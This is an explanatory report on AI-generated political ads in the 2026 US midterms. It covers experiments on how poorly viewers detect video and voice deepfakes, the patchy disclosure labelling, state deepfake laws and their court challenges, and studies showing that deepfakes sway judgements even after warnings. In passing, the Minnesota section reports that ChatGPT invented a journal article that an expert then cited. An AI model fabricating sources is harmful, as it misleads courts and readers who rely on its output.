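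So these viewers did not distinguish real videos from fake ones. The 16.4 percent mostly reflects how seldom people call a video fake when they watched it without suspicion and have to judge it from memory. Of the recent experiments, this one best imitates ordinary viewing, and its subject was political. But it used only two deepfakes, and two of the clumsier Grok clips might have produced quite different results.

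### Voices

Some campaign fakes are audio only, so voters have no picture to inspect. The Fulcrum's *My Generation Can Spot the Deepfake. That's Not Enough* describes a radio ad in which a clone of Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's voice lists her own failures. Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor, posted the ad online.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether a recording was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2 percent of the fakes and accepted 64.1 percent of the genuine recordings. In a 2021 version of the game, the figures were 72.9 and 72.7 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more sceptical of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

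Their data support a somewhat different explanation. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more genuine recordings, but they caught slightly fewer. Between the two games, their ability to tell real voices from fake ones (d') fell from about 1.21 to about 0.92, while their response bias (c) moved only from 0 to about −0.10, a slight shift towards answering "fake" that kept the hit rate from falling further. The recordings also changed, since at least one of the collections of genuine speech dates from after 2021, so some of the decline may come from the recordings rather than the listeners.

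The average also overstates how well listeners detect newer AI voices, because it includes many older systems. Listeners caught 61.3 percent of fakes made with commercial voice services, which a campaign could easily buy.

### Results from before the current generators

When tested, people tell real from AI-made media only slightly better than chance, if at all. Summaries of this research often say that they do no better than chance, a claim that goes back to *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024). It pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an accuracy of 55.5 percent overall and 57.3 percent for video. The uncertainty range for overall accuracy was 48.9 to 62.1 percent, which includes 50, so the pooled data could not rule out guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies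 of still faces, found a similar accuracy of 56.1 percent, and concluded that people do beat chance.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,901 students older videos, from a public collection dating from 2020. The students missed half of the deepfakes and accepted 75 percent of the genuine videos as real. This counts against the idea that everybody could spot a deepfake until recently.

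Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two early experiments on political deepfakes. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, people with more political knowledge were no better at detecting fakes than anyone else. In the second experiment, participants scrolled through a feed of eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes, which is closer to real life than watching isolated clips. The deepfakes were made with older technology, so the finding that they were no more deceptive than other fake news may no longer hold.

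Results for still images vary widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) groups a 2025 image quiz by Roca and colleagues at Microsoft with tests whose participants did only slightly better than guessing. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85 percent among 1,664 people judging faces from two leading image generators of mid-2025. That is far above the roughly 67 percent a participant would have scored by calling every face AI, since two-thirds of the faces in the pool were AI-made.

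The table puts the main video and voice tests on one scale. One row comes from *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), which collected 780 judgements of videos with sound. The d' and c values for Xue and colleagues are the averages they reported across individual viewers, while the others are calculated from each study's overall rates.

| Test | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
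|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Public speaking, silent | 53% | 24% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature, silent | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfakes with sound | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Müller and Choong | Voices only | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
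| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Older deepfakes, with and without sound | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |

People who know they are being tested catch between half and three-quarters of the fakes, and wrongly label between a fifth and somewhat more than a third of genuine material as fake. If 2 in 100 ads were AI-made, even people who did as well as the best row in the table would suspect about 22 of the 100, and would be right about 1 or 2 of those.

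### Flaws, sound and knowing the speaker

Advice to voters usually lists signs to look for. Interviewed by Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, the New York Times reporter Tiffany Hsu mentions unnaturally smooth images, mismatched reflections in the eyes, odd blinking, strange hairlines and backgrounds that break the laws of physics. She adds that clever prompting can avoid many of these. Kim and Kim asked participants which clues they had used. Among those on phones, people who looked at texture scored 4 points higher than the others, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. These gains are modest, and they come from still portraits that participants could study at leisure.

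Viewers who treat polish as a sign of AI can also mistake real footage for fake. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers judged only 48 percent of the genuine nature footage to be real, apparently because beautiful scenery looked synthetic to them. Political ads are full of golden wheat fields and perfectly lit families, so viewers who rely on this cue will probably reject many ads made without AI.

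Sound should help people spot fakes, because it can reveal errors that a silent test would hide, such as the mismatch Hany Farid found in the Talarico video. The highest d' in the table comes from a test with sound, but that test also used different fakes, so sound may not explain the score. *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) varied the cues within one experiment, with 36 observers, and found the highest accuracy when people could use visual cues. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared hearing participants with deaf and hard-of-hearing ones on an even mix of real and fake clips. The hearing group answered "fake" 49 percent of the time and the deaf and hard-of-hearing group 56 percent, so people with less access to sound may compensate by being more suspicious. Watching a muted ad on a phone could have the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

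Viewers of a campaign ad are often already familiar with the person on screen, unlike most laboratory participants. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), lists familiarity with the subject among the factors that influence detection. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants saw a speaker together with a name and judged whether it was really that person. They were right 81 percent of the time overall and 73 percent of the time on fakes, which is respectable, but the sample was very small.

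Familiarity can help only with politicians voters already know. The Fulcrum cites a poll in which 37 percent of Americans could name their own member of the House. A Texan who has heard James Talarico speak a dozen times may notice a wrong intonation in a deepfake of him, but a voter who first sees a candidate for lieutenant governor in a deepfake has nothing to compare it with.

### Age

An AI-generated ad against Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, showed him checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. He said its makers were "hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie," and after losing his primary in May he called the ad very effective on baby boomers. Gerbo (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Florida also think older viewers are at greater risk, because they tend to trust what they see and repetition strengthens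 that trust.

The test results are less consistent. The steepest decline with age was in Kim and Kim's test using portraits, where accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. Participants chose their own device, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which, but small screens plausibly make fine detail harder for older people to see. Xue and colleagues also found that older adults were less accurate, but did not rate their own ability correspondingly lower.

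Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age in how well people told real voices from AI-made ones, but they looked only at players aged 18 to 49. According to WashU's summary of the political deepfake experiments, people aged 65 and over detected the fakes as well as younger people did. In Utah, no age group had a meaningful advantage either, but everyone did so badly that older viewers had little room to do worse. Pehlivanoglu, one of the Florida researchers, tested students with an average age of about 20, so that study cannot show whether older people are worse at detecting fakes.

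Older voters are probably somewhat worse at close visual inspection, but it is still unclear whether they are worse at recognising a political fake. Massie's defeat is not evidence either way, because he also faced a Trump-backed opponent and millions of dollars in other spending.

A 17-year-old student writing in The Fulcrum argues that a habit of assuming political content may be synthetic protects young people better than any detection skill. In signal detection terms, that habit is a lower c, and it has Ben's problem, because it catches more fakes by also rejecting more real content. The same article cites a finding by the identity-verification firm iProov that only 0.1 percent of people identified every deepfake they saw. That is a harsh standard, since someone who is right 80 percent of the time would get 20 clips in a row right only about once in 90 attempts.

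Party made little difference in Utah, where Democrats, Republicans and independents recognised the deepfakes at rates between 15 and 19 percent. Xue and colleagues found Republicans somewhat less accurate than Democrats on non-political clips.

### Practice and training

People improve with practice, but not by much. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos from each of two older collections, were told the right answer after every video, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent on one collection and from 59.5 to 68.2 percent on the other. Participants caught more fakes and called real videos fake as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

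But these people had already seen the answers, so a perfect memory would have brought them to 100 percent, and they still got nearly a third wrong. The experiment mostly measured how well people remember which videos were fake, rather than whether they would recognise a new one. This is discouraging for fact-checkers, who correct one video at a time.

Müller and Choong's game is a better guide to how well people do on new material, because it drew clips from a large stock and revealed the answer after each one. Players averaged 67 percent in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than 15. They stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of the rise may come from weaker players giving up, since the number still playing fell from 1,768 to 136 by the fiftieth round.

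Diel and colleagues put accuracy at 65 percent in experiments that tried to improve it through feedback, AI assistance or exaggerating the flaws in fakes. Somoray and colleagues call the results of such attempts mixed. It is less clear that familiarity with AI helps. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people with more AI experience misjudged fewer fake videos, but that could be because they were more suspicious of all videos. In Utah, people who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes judged their video correctly 41 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who said they were not at all familiar.

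Telling people to look for fakes changes how they watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), participants watched 20 videos to understand them and then another 20 to decide which were AI-made. Once they knew that AI was a possibility, they stopped following the scene and started searching for anomalies. But in a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, cited by Kim and Kim, neither raising awareness nor paying people for correct answers improved detection. Awareness may also make people doubt real videos. In *seeing is not believing*, viewers were more doubtful about human-made videos after watching clearly labelled AI ones.

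### A 30-second ad, half-watched at home

None of these experiments used an actual ad from the 2026 campaign, and watching at home differs from taking a test in ways that could make AI-made ads either easier or harder to recognise. At home, nobody asks viewers whether an ad is AI-made. They may be cooking while it plays, and they cannot easily replay a television ad, whereas the students who judged the public-speaking clips could watch each one up to ten times. For these reasons, the hit rates in the table are probably too high for ordinary viewing, perhaps by a lot, and the Utah experiment supports that.

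False alarms should also be rarer at home than in a test. People look for fakes when they take a test in which half the clips are fake, but someone whose mind is on other things would not have most of Ana's 39 mistaken suspicions. The base-rate example therefore describes a voter who follows the advice to scrutinise every ad, and overstates the false alarms for one who doesn't.

Campaign ads also contain clues that researchers deliberately remove from their tests. Shykula and colleagues rejected any video with text on screen and cut the rest to five seconds without sound. A real ad has a sponsor's name, a narrator, several shots and sometimes a label, and voters may see it many times or hear about it on the news. Most importantly, it has a story whose plausibility voters can judge. Almost anyone could doubt, without looking for flaws in the image, that Massie checked into a hotel hand in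 hand with two of his political opponents. Laboratory clips of a stranger cooking or giving an interview lack this clue, so the tests underestimate how well voters can reject an outlandish scene. They are a better guide to milder fakes, in which a candidate says something he might well have said.

Most tests also treat each clip as either real or fake, but a single ad may combine genuine footage, a synthetic crowd and a cloned voice. A viewer who calls such an ad "real" may be right about some parts and wrong about others. To measure this, researchers would have to place actual AI-generated and ordinary ads in a normal programme without warning viewers, then ask them what they believed the candidate had said and done.

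## Labels on AI-generated ads

A disclosure label is a written or spoken notice in an ad stating that its sponsor used AI to make it. Voters do badly in tests of recognising AI-generated content, and labels could spare them from having to look for flaws. Most known AI-generated ads of 2026 did not have a label.

### Seven in ten ads without a label

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that 69 percent of the 164 ads on the project's list as of 4 September had no AI disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending, or roughly $62 million. That works out to an average of about $550,000 per unlabelled ad, compared with $345,000 per labelled ad. By 11 October the list had grown to 220 ads, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent had no disclaimer.

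The true share without a label was probably higher, because the list misses unlabelled ads that nobody recognised as AI. An unlabelled ad could still be legal, since some states have no disclosure law and many of the existing laws cover only deepfakes. A sponsor could usually add an AI-generated wheat field, for example, without disclosing it.

Viewers could easily miss the labels that did exist. The NRSC's Talarico label was faint for most of the video, and a caption hid the one on the fake Ossoff. Paxton's ad with the dancing Cornyn showed its notice only at the end, as The Texas Tribune (2026) describes. Viewers who scrolled on before then had to rely on the dancers' unnatural movements and the faceless people in the background. But the ad that showed Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen opened by disclosing that it was satirical and made with AI, according to the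 Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*.

Brian Shortsleeve's radio ad, which cloned Maura Healey's voice, had no explicit AI notice. Political Bytes' *AI-Generated Political Ads Raise Disclosure Concerns Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NBC News review, mentions a caption presenting the ad as what hers would sound like "if she was honest." Radio listeners would not see a caption. Shortsleeve's spokesman said the campaign adds a notice when viewers could reasonably fail to realise that it had used AI to depict someone. That policy lets the campaign decide what is obvious, and people who already know a clip is fake are badly placed to judge that.

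### What federal law left to others

On Election Day, no federal rule required labels on AI-generated ads. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act in 2023, which would require them, but Political Bytes reports that neither chamber had voted on it by March 2026.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write rules for AI ads. It pointed to an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign, which it said applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban hardly covers an attack ad that names its real sponsor. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, proposed in July 2024 that stations announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated material. The rule had not taken effect by the election and would not have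 covered online video.

Television stations could not require labels on all AI-generated campaign ads. The Communications Act forbids them to censor ads by legally qualified candidates, but they may refuse ads from outside groups. An Ohio station could have refused the super PAC's ad showing Sherrod Brown at the birthday party, or insisted on a label, but it would have had to run the same ad unchanged if Jon Husted's own campaign had submitted it.

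Social media companies have more freedom. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) notes that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads. Those rules may not cover a video that a campaign shares as an ordinary post and other users spread for free.

### Twenty-nine state laws

States had moved faster than Congress. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and that courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's count of 31, which most likely includes those two. Of the 29 states, 26 require disclosure. The other three ban election deepfakes, Minnesota and Texas for a set period before an election and Maryland all year. Wesleyan's ads had run in 34 states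 by October, so at least five of those states had no such law in effect.

Disclosure requirements vary by state. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, a California law known as AB 2355 requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." The court order against California's broader ban did not affect this law, so the state had somewhat more regulation than the national count suggests. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that some states prescribe exact wording and font sizes, others give only general guidelines, and exemptions for satire are common. Colorado and Utah require details such as who created the deepfake and when. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which software can read but television viewers cannot.

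Many laws apply only close to an election. Many also bind campaigns but not ordinary social media users, as The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* points out. A user can therefore crop the label off a campaign's video and repost it without breaking such a law.

Texas's deepfake ban covers little of what happened in the state's Senate race. The statute makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and publish it within 30 days of an election, if the purpose is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The NRSC released its Talarico video in March, almost eight months before the general election. If it had waited until October, it could have argued that the label ruled out any intent to deceive, and a prosecutor would have had to show that the label was too faint to count. The statute also covers only video, so it doesn't apply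 to a cloned voice on the radio. Talarico, a member of the Texas House, said he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation. He was responding to a Paxton ad in which, as Rogelberg describes it, a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

New York law requires campaigns to disclose AI use in ads like the one below, but at least one campaign did not comply. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a 43-second ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, in which AI versions of Zohran Mamdani and Kathy Hochul walk through a park and have a conversation that reflects badly on them. Small text throughout the ad names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but the ad never mentions AI. The New York State Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. If the board upheld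 the complaint only after the election, its finding would come too late for voters who had already watched the ad.

The directors of the Wesleyan project attribute the missing labels to the patchwork of state laws, according to the summary of *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). That is surely part of the explanation, but the Blakeman ad shows that a sponsor may omit the label even where the law is clear. The October figures also suggest that the patchwork is not the whole explanation. Wesleyan published its September count exactly 60 days before the election, when some of the time-limited rules were just starting to apply, and the unlabelled share did not fall over the next five weeks. This evidence is weak because three-quarters of the ads in the October total were already on the September list.

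### California and the free-speech objection

The main legal objection to these laws is that the First Amendment protects even false political speech, and that a compulsory label makes speakers say something they did not choose. The best-known proponent of this objection is Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad with an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" election content and exempted parody only if the creator labelled it as manipulated.

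Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he first found that the law treated speech differently according to its content and viewpoint, because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

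California passed the first half of that test. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, and he noted the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But AB 2839 failed the second half. He reasoned that candidates could already sue for defamation, and that the state could have written a narrower law about false voting dates and places, or allowed only the candidates harmed to sue. AB 2839 instead let anyone who received a deceptive video seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

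The labelling requirement failed too, largely because of the label's size. The notice would often have filled the entire screen, and Mendez cited an earlier ruling against a warning that took up 20 percent of an ad. A compulsory label on satire, he wrote, "would kill the joke." Viewers overlook small labels, but speakers can more easily call a larger label an undue burden. Mendez did not say what size would be acceptable.

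California replied that a label resembles the disclosures campaign finance law already requires, which courts judge by a more lenient standard. Mendez answered that humour is a creative work, unlike a finance notice, and that even plain transparency rules face strict scrutiny when they compel this sort of speech. The state also argued that its law covered only media that falsely appeared to be authentic records, so it did not apply to real parody. But the state had earlier told the same court that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one, and Mendez counted this against the state.

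The state's best point came from its expert, who said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and X's chatbot Grok were already counteracting them at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because the state had the burden of proof. The alternatives look much better for a post on X than for a television ad, where users can't attach notes. A defamation suit filed in October is also unlikely to end before the November election.

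Judges have struck down other laws too. California's AB 2655 would have made platforms remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez rejected it not on free-speech grounds but because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban in January 2026 because it discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Both states have since tried broader laws that do not single out elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images, took effect on 3 August, and Hawaii passed a law in July against deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. In mid-August, The Mercury News' *AI-generated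 content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reported that California lawmakers were still trying to regulate campaign material.

### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, mostly for procedural reasons. It prohibits spreading a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies from 90 days before a party's nominating convention or once absentee voting has started. A first offence can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to FindLaw, and a state or local candidate who breaks the law loses the nomination or the office.

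Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The law defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls had labelled his video as parody, so the judges held that it was not a deepfake and that he faced no threat of enforcement. Franson had shared a copy from Elon Musk's account without the label, so the law might well apply to her, but the judges refused her request because she had waited 16 months to sue. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

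Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video itself. In their petition for a rehearing, they argued that the statute's only test is how realistic a video is, with no exception for a notice beside it (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). In practice, a label in a title or caption disappears when somebody reposts the video, as happened when this one went from Kohls's account to Franson's. A notice in the picture itself is much more likely to survive reposting.

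The Eighth Circuit denied the rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page the lawyers have kept up to date. A judge dismissed one of X's claims in December 2025, but its First Amendment claim is still pending. Minnesota defended its law with two expert declarations arguing that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. One expert had used ChatGPT and cited a journal article it invented, and the district judge threw out that declaration.

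The Montana case may matter more for labels, because the state's 2025 law requires disclaimers on AI-generated attack ads rather than banning them outright. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, and his political action committee had sent voters AI-generated pictures of legislators. One set showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Candidates and their allies filed complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) reports that in August the state's regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that it would dismiss three of the complaints.

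In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as one for "negative" ads. If the flaw was that the law covered only negative ads, Mendez found the same flaw in California, and a state could fix it by requiring labels on flattering fakes too. If Watters objected to compelled labels in general, many of the other 25 disclosure laws could be vulnerable. A trial judge's ruling does not bind courts in other states, so those laws remained in force on Election Day.

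### What a label does to the viewer

A label works only if people notice it, understand it and change their minds. Viewers may well miss it, since even Hany Farid missed the label on the Talarico ad at first, and most people look at ads less closely than he did.

How much voters learn from a label depends on its wording. From California's required wording, viewers learn that AI generated or substantially altered an ad, but not which part. The same label would appear on an ad with a synthetic sunset and on one with an invented confession. A label reading "Jon Ossoff never said this" would be more useful to voters, but it would be much harder to get a campaign to print it.

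Researchers at New York University tested AI disclaimers in a 2024 experiment and found that they lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad, including when the ad attacked an opponent. This gives sponsors a reason to leave the label off or make it faint. An honest campaign that discloses a harmless use of AI may be viewed less favourably than a dishonest one that discloses nothing. If viewers react equally badly to every label, labels will discourage AI in general more than deception in particular. Viewers who think less of the sponsor may also still believe the ad, and a claim may go on influencing people who know that the pictures are fake.

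Labels on some ads can also change how viewers judge unlabelled ones. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported experiments in which warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Readers apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story. In the experiment *seeing is not believing*, labels on AI video clips had the opposite effect, making viewers doubt human-made clips. Both effects could occur in a campaign, and which is stronger probably depends on whether viewers think labelling is compulsory.

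A viewer who draws comfort from a missing label would usually be making a mistake, but at 2026 levels a small one. Suppose 2 in 100 ads are AI-generated and 69 percent of those have no label. The chance that an unlabelled ad is AI-generated is then

0.02 × 0.69 ÷ (0.02 × 0.69 + 0.98) ≈ 1.4 percent

compared with 2 percent for an ad picked at random. In a feed where 20 in 100 ads are AI-generated, the missing label lowers the chance from 20 to about 15 percent. It tells the viewer very little. If sponsors labelled 95 percent of their AI-generated ads, the chance in that second feed would drop to about 1 percent, and viewers would be right to trust unlabelled ads. The few sponsors who still broke the rule would then have the most convincing fakes of all. Better compliance would protect most viewers, but it would also make enforcement against the rest more important.

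### Etzioni's rule

Etzioni proposes a rule simpler than most of the statutes. If the person shown in an ad did not consent, the ad must carry a plain-language label or not air. The rule depends only on consent, so nobody has to decide whether the ad looks realistic or whether its sponsor meant to deceive. The table shows how the rule would apply to some of the campaign's ads, assuming it covers only material made with AI.

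| Ad | Label under the rule? | What an unwarned viewer might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| The fake Ossoff on farms | Yes | That he mocked farmers |
| Talarico reading his old posts | Yes | That he sat down and boasted about them |
| Josh Gottheimer boxing Trump | Yes, because of Trump | Almost nothing |
| Jasmine Crockett's crowd, if AI made it | No, she agreed to her own ad | That she drew a huge crowd |
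| The welcome-mat quotation without the lock, in ordinary editing | No | That Talarico wants an open border |

The rule works best on the first two ads in the table, which caused the most argument. It also requires labels on many ads that fool nobody, such as the California ad, described by The Mercury News, in which Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks the next governor.

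Legal challenges to the rule would probably centre on parody. Mendez thought a compulsory label would ruin a joke, whereas in the Eighth Circuit a label kept Kohls's parody out of trouble. The two decisions are compatible because Kohls had chosen his own label. The Massie ad suggests that Mendez overstated the damage, since Massie thought the ad had worked very well on older voters despite its opening notice. But Massie was not a neutral judge of why he lost, and a notice that does little harm to an ad may also do little to correct the false impression it gives. An exemption for parody would protect more speech, but the Patrick campaign also called its convincing fake of Vikki Goodwin a parody. Somebody would again have to decide which ads are obviously jokes, and the rule was attractive mainly because it avoided that decision.

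Applied literally to real footage, the rule would cover nearly every attack ad, since candidates do not agree to appear in their opponents' ads. It makes sense only if it is limited to AI, but then a campaign could use ordinary software to cut the mention of a lock from Talarico's sentence without having to label the ad. Supporters can fairly answer that a rule about fabricated scenes does not have to address every kind of dishonesty. Still, viewers used to seeing labels on fakes might trust a misleading edit more. The rule would also need a threshold, like California's "substantially altered," for cases such as real footage that a campaign has sharpened with AI.

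The rule's exception for consent also lets candidates mislead voters about themselves. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes an Andrew Cuomo ad from the New York mayoral race that used AI to show him as a subway conductor and a window washer. Voters were unlikely to believe it, and he had plainly agreed to it. An ad showing a candidate with an invented crowd is more deceptive, but the exception would still cover it because the candidate consented. AB 2839 was stricter because it required candidates to label deepfakes of themselves.

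The rule has a clear advantage over laws that bind only campaigns, because it depends on who appears in the ad and so would also cover outside groups' ads. These include the super PAC's ad depicting Brown, the NRSC's ad depicting Talarico and the Citizens for Sanity ad in which Talarico sings. Stations could enforce the rule against outside groups, whose ads they are free to refuse. They could not enforce it against candidates unless Congress changed the Communications Act, so the Collins and Blakeman campaigns could have run their ads on television without a label. Videos on social media don't "air", so a platform would have to hold back each one until it knew who was in it and whether they had agreed, or take it down after people had seen it. Mendez has already struck down one law that required platforms to remove deepfakes.

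## Whether the ads changed opinions or votes

A voter can know that an ad is fake and still think worse of the person in it. Someone may laugh at the synthetic Sherrod Brown lingering at a birthday party, not believe that the party took place, and still feel that he should have retired. An ad can also fool a voter without changing her vote. A committed Republican may believe that Jon Ossoff really sneered at farmers, but she was never going to vote for him. Tests of whether people can recognise AI are therefore very weak evidence of whether an ad persuades them.

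Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad in an ad they know is synthetic "might still have negative emotions about" that figure. People can't simply switch off such feelings. It would be more surprising if an ad they knew was fake also changed their beliefs about facts, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of a crime.

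### Deepfakes that work after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a one-minute video that seemed to come from a hidden camera in a bar. Seventy-five of them saw a deepfake in which Carter admits taking a bribe, after a warning that it was a deepfake. The other 100 got no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

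The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the gap. Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and they also averaged 0.87. More than half of those 52 judged Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

The second experiment, with 275 people, also included viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning. The third, with 223 British participants, used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat.

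| Experiment | What viewers saw | Average guilt rating | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confession drowned out | −0.40 | 12% |
| 1 | Deepfake with warning | 0.87 | 53% |
| 2 | Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10% |
| 2 | Deepfake without warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| 2 | Deepfake with warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| 3 | Genuine video without warning | 2.00 | 83% |
| 3 | Deepfake with warning | 1.04 | 56% |

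In the second experiment, the warning substantially reduced the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating, by about 63 percent, but did not eliminate it. Clark and Lewandowsky's closest measure to a vote was a question about Carter's suitability for public office. In the first experiment, warned viewers rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable than the control group did.

The main weakness is that John Carter doesn't exist, so some participants may have called him guilty the way filmgoers call a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, though no participant's written explanation suggested it. Participants also had almost no other information about him, whereas voters usually know a candidate's party and often have an opinion already. The people who believed the warning were not a random group. In the second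 experiment, the remaining effect among them was 0.44 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.85, so it could be close to zero.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with much larger samples, reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claims to have recognised the driver as a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Some first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false." The warning lowered their ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. In the second experiment, a voiceover told some viewers that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning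 and the voiceover together only halved the video's effect.

One explanation is that people dislike an unfinished story. Viewers who reject the accusation against Whittaker no longer know who was driving in the hit-and-run. Few campaign deepfakes leave a gap like that. A viewer who learns that Ossoff never mentioned farms on Instagram doesn't have to wonder who did, so the false belief may be easier to drop than in the experiment. The warning also said only "likely", which gives a viewer who takes it literally some reason to suspect Whittaker a little.

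In other respects, the experiments made warnings easier to notice than they are in a campaign. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while many labels on real ads were easy to miss.

Evidence on real politicians is thinner. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people watched genuine and deepfake videos of Joe Biden. How accurately they later remembered which videos were fake did not predict how their opinion of him changed. This result is equally consistent with O'Connor's view that knowing a video is fake doesn't undo the harm and with the possibility that the clips hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden, who was then president.

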